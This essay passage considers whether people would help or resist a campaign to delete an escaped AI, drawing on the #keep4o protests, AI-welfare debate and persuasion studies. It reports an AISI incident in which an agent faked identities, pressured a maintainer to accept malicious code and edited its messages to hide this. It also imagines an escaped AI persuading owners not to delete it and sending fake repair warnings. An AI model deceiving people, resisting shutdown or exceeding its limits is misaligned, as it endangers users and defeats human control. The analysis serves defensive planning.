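Some people have become attached to an AI model and fought to keep it. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, users protested under the hashtag #keep4o. The company restored the old model for paying customers within days.

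In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts from 381 accounts during those protests. About 27% expressed attachment, for example by calling the model a friend, and 13% described relying on it for work or other practical tasks. Posts that complained of losing a choice were more likely to demand rights. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that people were angry about how OpenAI withdrew the model as well as about losing it.

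OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026, after two weeks' notice. OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That would be about 100,000 people, based on the estimate of daily users in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). More than 21,000 people signed a petition to save the model (*OpenAI Just Killed the ChatGPT Model*, Small, 2026), but this time the company did not reverse its decision.

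For *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), Wu collected 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. Only 976 posts asked for long-term preservation or a way to run the model independently, such as public release of its weights. This count is approximate because Wu sorted the posts with GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the disputed model, and has not finished checking the results. The campaign to save the model was still going in October, when a supporter proposed that OpenAI release the weights as an archive, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site 量子位.

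Lai and Wu each studied only people who posted under the campaign's hashtag, so neither can show what share of users would resist losing a model. These protesters were a tiny group compared with ChatGPT's audience, but they were limited by not having the weights, which meant OpenAI could switch the model off without their help. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that some users tried to build their own versions by training another model on GPT-4o's answers, which can imitate its manner but does not copy the model. If the weights had been public, 100,000 devoted users could have kept GPT-4o running for as long as they liked.

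Devotion to GPT-4o may not carry over to a harmful escaped AI. GPT-4o was a legal product, its users had grown fond of it over months of conversation, and they risked little by protesting. Most people would have no such history with a program they found on their router, and keeping it might break the law or endanger their family.

However, some users stayed loyal to GPT-4o even though OpenAI faced several wrongful-death lawsuits that mentioned it. An escaped AI could be a copy of a popular companion, or could make friends after escaping. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) relays a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its withdrawal, which makes their attachment a safety concern.

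Of the posts in Wu's collection that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 28% said that no alternative was good enough. A campaign might therefore reduce resistance by offering people a safe model with a similar manner and letting them keep their saved conversations. It may not be able to give two weeks' notice, though, because the AI could spread during that time.

### Whether deleting an AI could be wrong

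Some people might refuse to cooperate because they think an AI has interests of its own. In October 2026 Anthropic announced a ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" toward its models. The company says it is highly uncertain whether the models have moral status, meaning whether their interests matter for their own sake. According to Business Standard's *Can AI 'feel' pain?* (2026), Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, argues that AIs are not conscious and do not suffer. He later called protecting model welfare "very dangerous" because he thinks models trained to believe their welfare matters will be very hard to control, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings* (2026).

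Suleyman's warning about control is separate from his claim about suffering. Training a model to care about its own welfare could be dangerous even if the model could suffer, so the warning does not show whether deleting the model would harm it.

Anthropic's uncertainty doesn't imply that people should leave an escaped AI running, either. The ban concerns needless cruelty, and deleting an AI that threatens people would not be needless. Governments kill infected poultry to stop epidemics, although few people doubt that chickens can suffer. Someone who believes each running copy is a separate being could object that a campaign might delete millions of them. Even then, the number of people in danger would also matter.

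Keeping one copy of the weights in secure storage, as laboratories keep smallpox, would let people decide later whether the AI was safe to run again. This might satisfy those who want the model preserved, but not those who think that switching it off is itself a harm. Someone could also steal the stored weights.

No one knows how many owners would act on such beliefs. Wu classified 3,371 posts as making claims about rights and welfare, but that category covers people's rights as well as AI's. The number of people who hold the belief matters more to a campaign than whether they are right.

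### An AI that argues its case

An escaped AI could ask an owner not to delete it. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 participants to test how well AI persuades people. In the first, people rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human, and rated it again. AI systems shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than elite debaters did, although the debaters had chosen the topics, prepared for weeks and could win up to £1,000.

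In another experiment, persuasion also affected how much of a £1 bonus participants gave to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, talking to an AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, and talking to a professional fundraiser raised it by 7 pence.

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) found much weaker effects in ordinary use. They gave 3,160 people a chatbot for everyday tasks for eight weeks. After four weeks, the chatbot began secretly arguing against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Other users had a normal chatbot throughout and then one openly persuasive conversation.

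The open conversation changed support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by 21 percentage points. Eight weeks of secret persuasion changed it by 1 point, too little to distinguish from zero, although a scale combining three questions showed a very small effect. About 40% of the people in the secret group never encountered the argument, even after the researchers added news stories and suggested topics to create openings for it. People in this group were slightly more likely to find the chatbot biased and less willing to keep using it.

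The two studies are compatible. An AI can be very persuasive once someone agrees to a conversation, but in daily life few people agree to one. An escaped AI would face the same difficulty.

When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI to short messages at human writing speed, it did no better than debaters they had coached. Its usual advantage seems to come from making far more factual claims, and participants largely could not tell which were false. The debaters wrote about 2,000 words an hour. The model that Zhou and Freeman ran across 15 TV boxes produced about half that. It would need about 18 minutes to write a reply as long as the study AI's usual ones, but a copy in a data centre would have no such limit.

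AI's effect on opinions also fades, and ten months after the typical conversation it had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. An AI that had talked an owner out of deleting it might have to keep persuading them, though some owners would forget about the matter and leave it running.

An AI would need to persuade only a small minority of users. If 1% of ten million device owners agreed to keep it, 100,000 copies would survive. Eradication is a weakest-link problem, so a small minority matters more than in an election, where a shift of 1% usually changes nothing. But neither study involved asking people to do anything dangerous. Agreeing with a chatbot about basic income carries no risk, and people may be more sceptical of an AI that is pleading for itself.

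### The maintainer who refused

In one real case, a person turned down an AI's deceptive request. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a hacking exercise with internet access and with some safety filters turned off. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project. The agent researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code.

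The maintainer refused the request. When someone challenged it in public, the agent edited its earlier messages to look harmless and considered starting again under another name. It also tried to get people to run harmful files. One member of the public suspected a file and opened it safely in an isolated environment. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm but warns that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

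*What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), an analysis by the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, considers this the most worrying of three incidents that summer because the agent combined hacking with the manipulation of people. The maintainer's refusal is encouraging, but maintainers, unlike most owners of a TV box, expect bad code from strangers and know how to inspect it. The maintainer also protected everyone by withholding approval, whereas a device owner who does nothing leaves the AI in place.

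### What deception and false alarms might do

Nobody has measured how official deception would affect a campaign against an escaped AI, so any prediction is an inference from vaccination. After the CIA's sham vaccination drive, vaccination rates fell in the Pakistani districts most sympathetic to the Taliban, even for vaccines the CIA had not used. An intelligence agency might be tempted to hide spyware in a clean-up tool because millions of people would install it. If the public found out, computer owners might refuse both the tool and ordinary security updates.

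Outsiders can inspect software, unlike a vaccinator's promise. A government could publish the tool's code and let independent experts check that owners received exactly that version. Kano's experience suggests that owners would also care who the experts were. People who distrust their government might accept a tool that a consumer group or a foreign university had tested.

False alarms could do similar damage without any dishonesty. Villagers in Khyber Pakhtunkhwa have boycotted repeated polio drives that brought them nothing else. People who had twice lost their internet connection because of an AI that was never on their devices might likewise ignore the third warning. This would be more likely near the end of a campaign, when most warnings would be false. Prompt apologies and compensation might help, but that too is a guess.

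An escaped AI could also send false warnings with a link to a harmful "repair" program. The caution that protected the software maintainer would then lead sensible people to delete genuine notices too. Quarantine by an internet provider is harder to fake than an email because the customer can phone the company to check.
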